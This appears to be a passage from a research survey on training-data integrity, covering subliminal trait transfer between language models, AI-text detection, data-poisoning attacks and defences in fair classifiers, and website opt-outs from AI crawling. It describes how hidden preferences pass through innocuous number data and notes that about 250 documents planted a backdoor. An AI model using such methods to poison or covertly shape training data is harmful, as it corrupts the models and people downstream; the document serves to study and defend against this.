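A native speaker can recognise a bad Greenlandic translation, but some contamination is invisible to any reader. In 2025, Cloud and others described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the setup:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats.
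2. Have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. Remove anything that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, and ask for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The previous section's experiment with German and lists of numbers relied on a similar transfer.

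Transfer seemed to depend mainly on teacher and student starting from the same model. Cloud's team proved that, under certain conditions, a student that starts out identical to its teacher and learns from the teacher's output will have its parameters move in a similar direction to the teacher's, whatever the output is about. They found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a shared starting point is required.

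Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it makes a large difference but is not necessary. They repeated the number experiment with many combinations of small models and training settings. For each combination, they counted how often a student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

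| Teacher and student | Runs above every unbiased student | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

All rows but the last come from one family of 160-million-parameter models. How often each number appears seems to carry part of the signal. When the researchers replaced each number with a random one drawn from the teacher's overall frequencies, the new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in that family, but only 5% to 36% in another. Earlier studies had found that such changes removed most of the effect. Tang and colleagues also showed that transfer does not depend on the fine-tuning method LoRA, although *Subliminal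 Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties it to that method.

Most of this work concerns harmless preferences, although other researchers have started to study whether misaligned behaviour spreads the same way. A teacher's bias may affect more than the trait a developer thinks to test. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquired related traits too.

A filter that checks each example can't stop this, because no single example contains anything objectionable. Knowing which model generated the data is more useful, because a developer could then avoid data from a teacher that shares the student's starting point, or paraphrase that data with a different model. If a teacher turned out to be faulty, the developer could also find every dataset it had produced. A provenance entry such as "synthetic, from an open model" would be too vague for either purpose.

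Recording the teacher's name may not be enough either. Tang and colleagues implanted the same preference in different ways and found that teachers with about the same bias passed on different amounts of it. A developer who measured only the teacher's bias would have missed this difference, so a full record should include what the teacher learned from.

### Detecting and labelling machine-made text

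If nobody recorded which pages a model wrote, developers have to rely on detectors, which look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors are better at estimating a total than at judging a page. If a detector's error rates are known, the true share of AI text is

(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written pages and 5% of human-written ones, and it flags 23,000 pages out of 100,000. Correcting for those error rates gives a true AI share of (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 24%. The flagged share of 23% is close to this because the two kinds of error nearly cancel in the count. But a developer who deleted the flagged pages would still lose 3,800 human-written pages and keep 4,800 AI-written ones.

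Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different languages, lengths and types of site. One of their two detectors caught only 15.1% of the AI text in a non-English benchmark. At that rate, it would miss about 14,400 of 17,000 AI-written pages, so they used it only on pages with English.

AI detectors can also harm the people whose writing they flag. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the score cannot establish whether the story was machine-written.

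Developers could try to avoid AI text by favouring heavily linked sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked sites contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. But small businesses, local organisations and personal sites make up most of the bottom two tiers, which hold 70.5% of all pages. The Nigerian clinic's page would probably be in one of those tiers.

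Labels added when the text is generated could be more reliable. One example is a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that software can recognise later. It works only if the model's operator adds it, and rewriting or translating the text can weaken it. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists filtering by provenance among the remedies for model collapse, but most text on the web carries no such label.

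Translation plug-ins can leave traces on the pages they translate. The team behind ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for spotting common plug-ins removed most of what it had collected in some small languages. A pipeline that saves only the readable text may discard the traces these rules rely on.

Crawl dates also help rule out chatbot text. If Common Crawl saved a page before 2022, a chatbot almost certainly did not write it, although older translation software may have. A developer who trained only on such pages would avoid most AI text but exclude everyone who began publishing online later.

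## Do defences against tampering fall hardest on small groups?

Many defences against poisoning discard unusual examples, and a small group's examples are often unusual. Like a rule that keeps only older web pages, these defences protect the integrity of the data but reduce its coverage. Conversely, methods that give small groups more influence also give more influence to anyone who plants data in those groups. Researchers have proved that no algorithm can always avoid the resulting unfairness. In experiments, however, removing suspicious data has made some models fairer and others less fair.

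### Two ways to go wrong

A hypothetical dataset has 99,000 genuine examples from a majority group, 1,000 genuine examples from a minority group, and 250 poisoned examples that an attacker has labelled as minority. The poisoned examples are 0.25% of the data. To help the minority, the developer reweights the data so that both groups count equally. The poisoned examples are a fifth of the 1,250 examples labelled as minority, which now carry half the total weight. They therefore carry 10% of the total weight, so reweighting has made the attacker 40 times as influential.

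The developer could instead discard the 2% of examples with the highest loss, or 2,005 examples. This might remove all 250 poisoned ones. But if the minority's genuine examples also tend to have high loss, the rest might be 600 from the minority and 1,155 from the majority. The minority would lose 60% of its genuine data and the majority 1.2%. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of a group's sample size, the minority's error would rise by 58%.

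Trimming is even worse when it misses some of the poison. If it removed the same 600 genuine minority examples but only 200 of the 250 poisoned ones, the minority would have 400 genuine examples and 50 poisoned ones left. The poison's share of the group would fall from 20% to 11%. Removing four fifths of the poison would cut its share by less than half, because most of the genuine examples would be gone too.

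### How a fairness rule can help an attacker

Developers can also require a model to meet a fairness condition during training. One common condition, equalized odds, requires the same error rate in each group, both among people whose true answer is yes and among those whose true answer is no. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested how this condition holds up under attack. The researchers trained models on COMPAS, a collection of records about American criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend.

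The attacker could add records equal to 10% of the clean data. In one version, the attacker could only choose among real records. In another, the attacker could also reverse their labels. The next table gives the largest difference in error rates between Black and white defendants on clean test data, averaged over 100 runs. The attack columns show the most damaging attack reported for each model.

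| Largest gap allowed in training | No attack | Attacker chooses real records | Attacker can also reverse labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

A fairness condition made the models much fairer when there was no attack. When the training data was poisoned, stricter conditions made the models less fair, because a model could satisfy the condition on that data and still fail it on real people.

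The most effective attack put most of its records in the smallest combination of race and label. A model with no fairness condition in effect ignored these records, getting nearly all of them wrong. A fair model could not do this, because its error rates for the two groups had to match. Its accuracy fell for both groups, and it fell more for white defendants, the larger group, than for Black defendants.

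Reversing labels added little to the damage. This is worrying because an attacker can make the dataset unrepresentative using real records, and a check of each record would find nothing false in them. However, Chang and colleagues first moved the hardest records from the clean training and test data into the attacker's pool. The attack may be weaker on ordinary data, which already contains such records.

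### A limit on every algorithm

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the problem. They considered yes-or-no decisions about members of two groups. An attacker controls each training example with probability α and can replace the controlled examples with anything. The attacker knows the algorithm and all the other data. The algorithm sees only the corrupted dataset, but has as much data and computing time as it needs.

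They measured unfairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the shares of each group that the model accepts. They proved that for any algorithm there is a case in which, with a probability of at least one half, the chosen model's gap exceeds that of a better available model by at least

α / (2P₀P₁(1 − α))

Here P₀ is the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ is the larger group's. If the formula gives more than 1, the limit is 1, which means complete unfairness. When α is 0.25%, the excess is 0.5 percentage points for two groups of equal size, 1.4 points if the smaller group is 10% of the population, and 12.7 points if it is 1%.

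The proof describes two situations that an attacker can make look identical. In an invented example, 100,000 job applications include some from people with one of two rare certificates, C or D. In the first situation, people with C are qualified members of the minority, and people with D are unqualified members of the majority. In the second, C and D are swapped. The algorithm has to choose between accepting C and rejecting D, or doing the reverse.

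Each certificate appears on 125 genuine applications. The attacker forges 125 more for each, copied from the other situation, so the algorithm receives the same data in both. Whatever method it uses, it must choose the wrong rule at least half the time in one of the two situations. The wrong rule rejects 125 qualified people out of a minority of about 1,000, or 12.5%. It also accepts 125 unqualified people from a majority of about 99,000, or 0.1%. Together these give the 12.7 points, allowing for rounding. A larger dataset would not help, because the proportion of forgeries would be the same.

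A second theorem describes an attack that is harder to notice because a test of overall accuracy would not reveal it. In some cases, the chosen model is as accurate as any available model, but its gap is α/(2P₀) larger than necessary, or 12.5 points in this example.

Konstantinov and Lampert found a similar limit for equal opportunity, which requires a model to accept the same share of qualified people in each group. This limit depends on how many qualified people the smaller group has. If only a fifth of a 1% minority is qualified, the excess gap can be at least 63 points.

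These are worst cases, and the proof uses an extreme example in which even the right rule accepts nearly all of the majority and only an eighth of the minority, so its gap is already 87 points. Other sets of rules are immune, because a rule that rejects everyone has no gap whatever the attacker does. Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that, given enough data, some simple algorithms keep the extra unfairness below a fixed multiple of α/P₀. But for a 1% minority and 0.25% poison, that bound is too large to guarantee anything.

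### What randomised decisions can protect

The impossibility theorem applies to algorithms that must pick one model from a fixed list. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this requirement by letting a model answer at random some of the time, with separate probabilities for each group.

For demographic parity, this prevents most of the loss in overall accuracy. In the dataset with 250 poisoned examples, the poison can change the minority's apparent acceptance rate by up to 20 percentage points. To make the groups' rates match, the algorithm might have to replace the model's prediction with a weighted coin toss for about a fifth of the minority. Since the minority is 1% of the population, this affects about 0.2% of all decisions. The loss in accuracy is roughly proportional to α, and no algorithm could do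 better under this attack, even without a fairness condition.

Other fairness conditions are more fragile:

| Condition | What has to be equal between groups | Accuracy an attacker can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people accepted | On the order of α |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified people accepted | On the order of √α |
| Equalized odds | Shares of qualified and unqualified people accepted | A constant amount, however small α is |
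| Predictive parity | Share of accepted people who are qualified | A constant amount, however small α is |

When α is 0.25%, √α is 5%, or 20 times as large, although these results leave out constant factors. Equalized odds is fragile because an attacker can set both of a small group's error rates to almost any value, and the condition then forces the model to do just as badly for the majority. This fits what Chang and colleagues observed on COMPAS.

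Randomised answers protect overall accuracy better than they protect the minority, a fifth of whom could receive random decisions. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that overall accuracy can stay optimal when the attacker has destroyed nearly all the useful information about the small group. They also require equal treatment only on the corrupted data, whereas Konstantinov and Lampert measured it on clean data. A model could accept equal shares of both groups in the corrupted data while its acceptance rates for real applicants differ by about 20 percentage points.

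Requiring equal opportunity can make a deliberate attack worse, but it can also correct some ordinary errors in data. Chang and colleagues describe a result by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl about data that under-represents a group or mislabels its members in a uniform way. With unlimited data and a separate model for each group, requiring equal opportunity can recover the most accurate model for the true population.

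### Does trimming make models less fair?

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, tested what happens when a developer discards high-loss examples. They found that in the COMPAS dataset, the smallest combination of gender and label had the highest loss throughout training. Examples from that group would therefore be the most likely to be discarded.

They flipped 10% of the training labels, choosing either the ones that would hurt accuracy most or ones from a single group. They then compared ordinary training with trimming and with their own method. The table shows how far any group's rate of positive predictions was from the overall rate, among people with the same true label. Zero would mean the rates were equal.

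| Data | Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Trimming | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | In either group | 0.123 | 0.145 | 0.044 |
| COMPAS | In one group | 0.668 | 0.573 | 0.084 |
| Synthetic | In either group | 0.557 | 0.424 | 0.064 |
| Synthetic | In one group | 0.405 | 0.315 | 0.040 |

Trimming made the model fairer in three of these four tests, presumably because the flipped labels had caused much of the unfairness. In the other, it made the model less fair, but only by about as much as fairness varies between runs of ordinary training. So trimming may help a small group if it removes enough of the attacker's damage to outweigh the loss of genuine data.

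For each label, the new method limits how many of the retained records can come from each group, and it keeps the records with the lowest loss up to that limit. During training, it raises the limit for a group on which the model performs badly. On COMPAS with labels flipped in either group, its accuracy was only 52.1%, compared with 53.6% for trimming and about 50% for random guessing.

Separate limits for each group do not help distinguish genuine examples from poisoned ones within a group. In the invented dataset, 600 genuine minority examples and 250 poisoned ones all had high loss. If loss could not separate the two kinds and a developer discarded 250 of the 850, only about 74 of those discarded would be poisoned. The minority would keep more of its genuine data, but about 176 poisoned examples would remain.

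### Poison that gets past the filter

Trimming works best when poisoned examples stand out, but attackers can design them not to. Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang developed attacks that break common methods of sanitizing data. In *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) designed F-Attack specifically for fair models. It repeatedly searches for the record that a fair model would predict worst within a set distance of typical records with the same label. Because these records need not be the worst for an ordinary model, they lie closer to genuine data than those of an earlier attack.

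The researchers tried F-Attack on the Adult dataset, a set of census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. One of the defences they tested removes records far from their nearest neighbours with the same label. When the attacker added poisoned records equal to 10% of the clean data and marked them as women, the model's accuracy was 76.8% without a defence and 65.5% with this filter, a larger drop than the attack itself had caused.

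Xu and colleagues proposed a defence called Robust Fair Classification, which treats each combination of group and label separately:

1. Find the direction in which the records in the combination vary most.
2. Take the records furthest out in each direction as two sets of suspects, each containing at most about a tenth of the combination.
3. Remove one set at a time, retrain the model, and measure its accuracy and fairness on a separate clean dataset.
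4. Permanently remove the set whose removal gives the best result, and repeat.

This reduces the risk of discarding a rare group, because removals that make the model much less fair get a low score. The next table compares the method with SEVER, an existing defence that removes examples with an abnormal influence on the model. The amount of poisoned data equals 15% of the clean data. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the difference between the shares of high-earning women and men that the model correctly identifies.

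| Defence | No attack | Poison marked as women | Poison marked as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7%, 3.7 points | 68.6%, 4.7 points | 77.5%, 22.1 points |
| SEVER | 81.2%, 4.0 points | 76.5%, 4.8 points | 75.5%, 9.1 points |
| Robust Fair Classification | 81.1%, 4.1 points | 80.0%, 3.7 points | 79.5%, 5.3 points |

Without a defence, poisoned records marked as women mainly reduced accuracy, while those marked as men created a large gap between men and women, even though men outnumber women in the Adult data. An attacker therefore does not always have to target the smaller group to make a model unfair.

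The advantage was smaller on COMPAS, where some other defences produced fairer but less accurate models. The data included white, African American and Hispanic defendants, but Xu and colleagues placed poison only in the first two groups because the Hispanic group was much smaller. The experiment therefore did not test the most relevant case, in which an attacker targets a group with few records. The defence also needs a clean dataset for its tests, and all the models were linear.

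### Training for fairness and integrity together

*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses trusted data during training as well as for checking the result. It illustrates the problem with ten loan applicants, five men and five women. A model with no fairness condition gets all ten right, and a fair one gets eight right. After an attacker flips the labels of two men, the first model gets nine right and the fair model only six. The fair model does worse because its fairness condition corrects for the attacker's changes as if they were bias.

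FR-Train trains a model against two others. The first is trained to predict a person's group from the main model's predictions, which pushes the main model to treat the groups alike. The second is trained to distinguish the training records, paired with the main model's predictions, from a small trusted dataset, which pushes the main model to make predictions consistent with the trusted labels. The second model's outputs are also used to give suspicious records less weight.

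In the main tests, the attacker flipped 10% of the labels, and the trusted dataset was 5% as large as the training set. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 57.0% for a method that addressed only fairness, and from 67.6% to 67.0% for FR-Train. On the Adult data, it fell from 76.7% to 56.3% for the fairness-only method and from 82.4% to 80.9% for FR-Train. Cleaning the data first, with another method that used the same trusted dataset, worked less well. For one fairness method on COMPAS, the lower group's acceptance rate was 79% of the higher group's without cleaning and 56% with it.

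FR-Train's 67.0% accuracy on COMPAS is less impressive than it looks. A simpler method that reweights examples to correct biased labels was 67.1% accurate both before and after the attack. FR-Train averaged 65.3% over ten runs, so the 67.0% came from a better run than usual.

The origin of the trusted dataset also matters. The researchers labelled it by paying online workers to guess whether each defendant would reoffend and averaging up to 11 answers per defendant. These labels were about as accurate as a trained model that was right 65.9% of the time, so about a third of the "clean" labels were probably wrong. Using true labels instead made the model slightly fairer and hardly changed its accuracy.

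Even an imperfect trusted dataset may be better than a poisoned one. In their 2021 comparison on COMPAS, Roh and colleagues found that FR-Train was 62.0% accurate with a clean trusted dataset and 50.2% accurate with one as corrupted as the training data. Its fairness was about the same in both cases, so a developer who checked only fairness would have missed the difference in accuracy.

### When nobody recorded the groups

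These methods require a record of each person's group. Some other methods avoid this by concentrating on the examples with the highest loss, in the hope that these include any group the model serves badly. One version trains on only the highest-loss few per cent. If a developer chose the highest-loss 2% of the invented dataset, the model would train on the same 2,005 examples that trimming discards, and 12% of them would be poison.

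Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that such methods performed poorly and unstably on large, realistic tasks, and that sensitivity to outliers was one direct cause. They changed the training objective so that the model would avoid fitting likely outliers but still concentrate on hard examples. This improved performance and stability in their experiments on large datasets.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO's training procedure because nobody has proved that it converges. The procedure filters examples informally and can fail even to estimate an average when some values are corrupt.

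### Ordinary cleaning

Routine cleaning can affect fairness even when nobody has tampered with the data. By default, machine learning software often drops records with missing values or fills in the gaps. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that this can have an important effect on fairness. For example, if 2% of a majority and 30% of a minority left a question about income blank, dropping incomplete records would remove the minority's data at 15 times the majority's rate. Filling the gaps with the average income would keep those people in the data, but could record the wrong income for many of them.

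The order of the steps matters too. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) tested removing planted records, removing duplicates and correcting for bias. On one of its two datasets, correcting for bias first produced a less fair model than correcting for it last.

In the invented dataset, a developer might first calculate weights that give each group half the total, then trim the 2,005 high-loss examples. The minority's 400 remaining examples would have only 24% of the total weight, because the developer calculated their weights for a group of 1,250. Recalculating the weights after trimming would restore the balance but would not bring back the lost examples.

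*Data Quality Awareness* (2024), a survey of methods for improving data, lists the effect of cleaning on fairness as an open research direction. It suggests that developers could choose cleaning methods by their effect on fairness as well as accuracy.

### Privacy noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. A training method has this property at level ε if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For k records, the factor is at most e^(kε). If ε is 0.01, the limit is about 1.01 for one record and 12 for 250 records.

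A small enough ε therefore also limits what an attacker can do with 250 poisoned examples. But the same guarantee applies to 250 genuine examples from a small group, so the model can't learn much from them either.

Differentially private methods typically add random noise, which affects small groups more. To publish a group's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard method adds noise in proportion to 1/(nε), where n is the size of the group and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For the same ε, the noise in the average for 1,000 people is 99 times as large as for 99,000 people. When training neural networks, developers also limit how much each example can change the model. This limit most affects the examples that would otherwise change the model most, which are often those the model still gets wrong. If a small group has more than its share of those examples, the limit will slow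 the model's learning about that group most.

### From tables to language models

The experiments on COMPAS and the Adult data used tables of at most about 45,000 records, with yes-or-no predictions and a known group for each person. They are weak evidence about language models, whose training documents rarely come with a reliable record of who wrote them. But developers face similar choices when they decide how often to repeat a document and which documents to discard.

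If a developer repeated all the text in a small language seven times, as the Olmo team did with some of its best pages, 36 poisoned pages would appear 252 times. This is slightly more than the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, although seven copies of a page may have less effect than seven different pages.

A model trained mostly on English would find much genuine Javanese text hard to predict. A filter that discards hard-to-predict text could therefore remove most of the Javanese if it used a single threshold for all languages. A separate threshold for Javanese would keep more, but someone who reads the language would still have to check whether the strangest pages were poisoned or just unusual.

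## What do consent and opt-outs do to who is represented?

Filters and security checks remove text that looks bad, but a corpus can also lose good text when the owner refuses to let AI developers use it. Owners of large news, science and health sites refuse more often than owners of small sites, so obeying refusals changes whose writing a model learns from. This has so far barely lowered models' scores on general tests, but those tests don't measure which groups lost coverage. Developers can instead ask people for permission and pay them, which can improve coverage but costs too much for the largest datasets.

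### How owners refuse

The usual opt-out signal is robots.txt, a small text file in a site's main directory that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Suppose the Nigerian clinic's file contains two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash blocks GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, from the clinic's whole site. But the file does not name CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so Common Crawl can still copy the page on burns into its archive, where any developer, including OpenAI, can find it. Nobody can tell from the file whether the clinic wanted to keep its advice out of all AI training or objected only to OpenAI.

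Website owners also make mistakes when they try to block crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) found that 4.5% of websites blocked crawler names that Anthropic says it does not own, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler it does use. Of the sites that blocked any major AI organisation, 91.5% blocked OpenAI and 52.2% blocked Meta, probably because few owners can keep up with the full list of crawlers. A site's terms of service can set more specific conditions, such as allowing research but not commercial use. However, most crawlers ignore these terms, which often contradict the site's robots.txt.

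Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) logged visits by 130 self-declared bots to 36 websites over 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

The person who runs the server hosting an image often doesn't own the image. Lee, Hong and colleagues studied CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images, in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025). The list gives the address of each image file but not of the page where the image appeared. If a photographer stores pictures on Amazon's servers, anyone checking for permission will find Amazon's terms instead of the photographer's. Some owners refuse through watermarks, captions or data inside the image file, and checking only one of these misses most of the refusals in the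 others.

A newer format called Content Signals lets a site specify which uses it allows, instead of which crawlers. A site can add the line "search=yes, ai-train=no" to its robots.txt, which makes the purpose clear but doesn't show who made the decision.

### Who refuses

Longpre and colleagues checked archived robots.txt files and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024 for about 14,000 of the web domains behind three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The share of the corpora's tokens from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from less than 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

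The largest sources are also very different from a typical site:

| | 2,000 largest sources | Random sample of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive robots.txt | 26.5% | 3.4% |
| Restrictive terms of service | 51.2% | 15.7% |
| News or periodicals | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Blogs | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| Organisation or personal sites | 12.7% | 71.2% |

Longpre and colleagues expected that when crawlers obey opt-outs, news sites and forums make up less of the data they collect, while shops, organisations and older text make up more. How much data a developer loses depends both on whether it obeys opt-outs and on which developer it is. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites holding 4.1% blocked Meta's.

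Respecting refusals can also make the remaining news less reliable. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites (cited in Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). If a crawl started with nine reputable pages for every page of misinformation, and these percentages applied to the developer's own crawler, obeying every refusal would leave about four reputable pages for every page of misinformation.

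### When the platform decides

Lawenda crawled 3,445,751 reachable sites in October 2026, covering every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl. The share of sites with an opt-out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda compared the opt-out files with website platforms' templates to separate owners' choices from default settings. Defaults accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs, 71% of Slovak ones and 15% to 20% of those in the other three countries.

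| Platform | Setting | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare (all five countries) | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

These platforms have different customers, so the default may not explain the whole difference. But the opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled Shoptet shops between August and September 2026, and so many owners are unlikely to have independently made the same decision within weeks. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%.

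A default can protect owners who would never have found the setting, but it also decides for them, and nobody has asked these shopkeepers what they want. It is also unclear why some small sites don't opt out. Their owners may be happy to contribute, may want to appear in AI search, or may never have heard of robots.txt. Sites on a list of popular websites opted out 3.6 to 13.0 times as often as other sites, so the pattern Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 has persisted.

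Lee and colleagues prefer an opt-in system, in which developers use only what owners have offered. This would settle the question of consent, but the low figures in the table suggest that few owners change any AI setting. Unless someone asked or paid the owners, most small sites would probably disappear from the training data, whatever their owners wanted.

Sites that opt out can also be missing from statistics on opt-outs. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler rarely appears in its archive or in studies based on it. Lawenda checked this with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the official Slovak registry. Of the reachable domains, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites listed from Common Crawl. The Common Crawl list understated the opt-out rate by about a third.

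### What obeying opt-outs costs

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on everything and one trained only on text whose owners have not opted out. They took FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, and news, science and health sites were among the largest losses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version of the corpus.

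The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the compliant model averaged 42.8. The compliant model's lead comes from one test, Winogrande, which asks which of two things a sentence refers to. It scored 57.5 on that test, compared with 52.2 for the other model and about 50 for guessing. On the other nine tests, the compliant model averaged 41.1 and the other 41.4, and neither difference in averages means much. Also removing 1,158 news publishers cut the corpus by a further 4% but barely changed the average, which was 42.6, perhaps because other sites reprint the news.

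Medicine was an exception. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues took a compliant model that had already been trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on claims about health and science. Adding unrelated news or science sites changed scores by about one point at most, so the medical gain is probably real. The gain did not appear consistently in models trained on 100 billion tokens in total, so small experiments may underestimate how much compliance lowers a larger model's performance.

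Equal average scores also do not show equal coverage of groups, and none of these tests breaks down results by dialect, region or community. Suppose one community's writing makes up 1% of a corpus, and 80% of that writing is on a single forum that opts out. The corpus loses 0.8% of its text, which would hardly affect an average score, but the community loses 80% of its examples. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, the model's error for that community more than doubles.

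The experiment also gave both models the same amount of text, because English, unlike Javanese, has plenty of other pages to replace the missing ones.

The best evidence on other languages comes from Apertus, the open model from a Swiss public consortium. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to everything crawled since 2013, so an owner who opted out in 2024 also had older pages removed. Other developers usually apply only the opt-outs in force when a page was crawled, if any.

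Obeying opt-outs removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. In a corpus that was 60% English, those losses would raise the share of other languages from 40% to 41%.

The 4% is an average over very different languages, and the team checked robots.txt only for the million largest English domains and the million largest non-English ones. Many sites in the smallest languages were probably too small to be checked, so the team would have kept their text even if the owners had opted out. Some of the apparent coverage of these languages may therefore come from sites that had opted out. The figures also predate Shoptet's new default, which would remove more Czech and Slovak text if the team repeated the work today.

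### Paying for consent

Sony AI took the opposite approach with FHIBE, a set of photographs for testing whether computer vision systems treat people fairly. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries or areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). The people in the photographs agreed in writing to this use and described their own age, ancestry and pronouns. Their median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage.

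People pictured in Sony's image dataset can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then releases a new version without their images and tells every user to delete the old one, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Withdrawal cannot undo research or software already produced with the images.

In tests using FHIBE, models tended to do best on people under 30, people with lighter skin and people with Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people with African ancestry, although this varied between models. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, sometimes replied to a neutral question about a person's job with "drug dealer" or "prostitute".

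The detailed labels also helped to explain some errors. Three face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They suggest making such models more accurate across hairstyles instead of collecting more faces from particular groups, which can add to the intense scrutiny some marginalised groups are already under.

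Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images for FHIBE, or $10.75 each, and another $450,000 for quality checks, legal work and a data platform. Only 10,318 images made it into the dataset, so each cost about $74, not counting the time of 25 staff. At $10.75 an image, a dataset as large as CommonPool would cost $138 billion. Sony's terms restrict FHIBE to evaluation, with an exception for training methods that detect or reduce bias.

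The dataset has its own imbalances. The next table compares it with estimates for COCO, an older collection of photographs that researchers often use.

| Where the photographs come from | FHIBE | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 34.2% |
| North America | 6.0% | 48.3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| High-income economies | 11.5% | 89.1% |
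| Low-income economies | 0.3% | 0.4% |

FHIBE reversed the usual imbalance between continents but did not improve the representation of the poorest countries. For a test, the number of images matters more than the share. Europe's 4.4% is about 450 images, enough for some comparisons, but 0.3% is only about 30. Participants needed a fairly modern camera or phone and had to pass an English test, which may have excluded some people. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China and four American states, presumably for legal reasons.

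Sony planned for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry but did not achieve this. Adding skin tone and finer ancestry categories produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. If a model gets all nine right, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 28% (the 95% upper confidence bound), and higher if several images show the same person.

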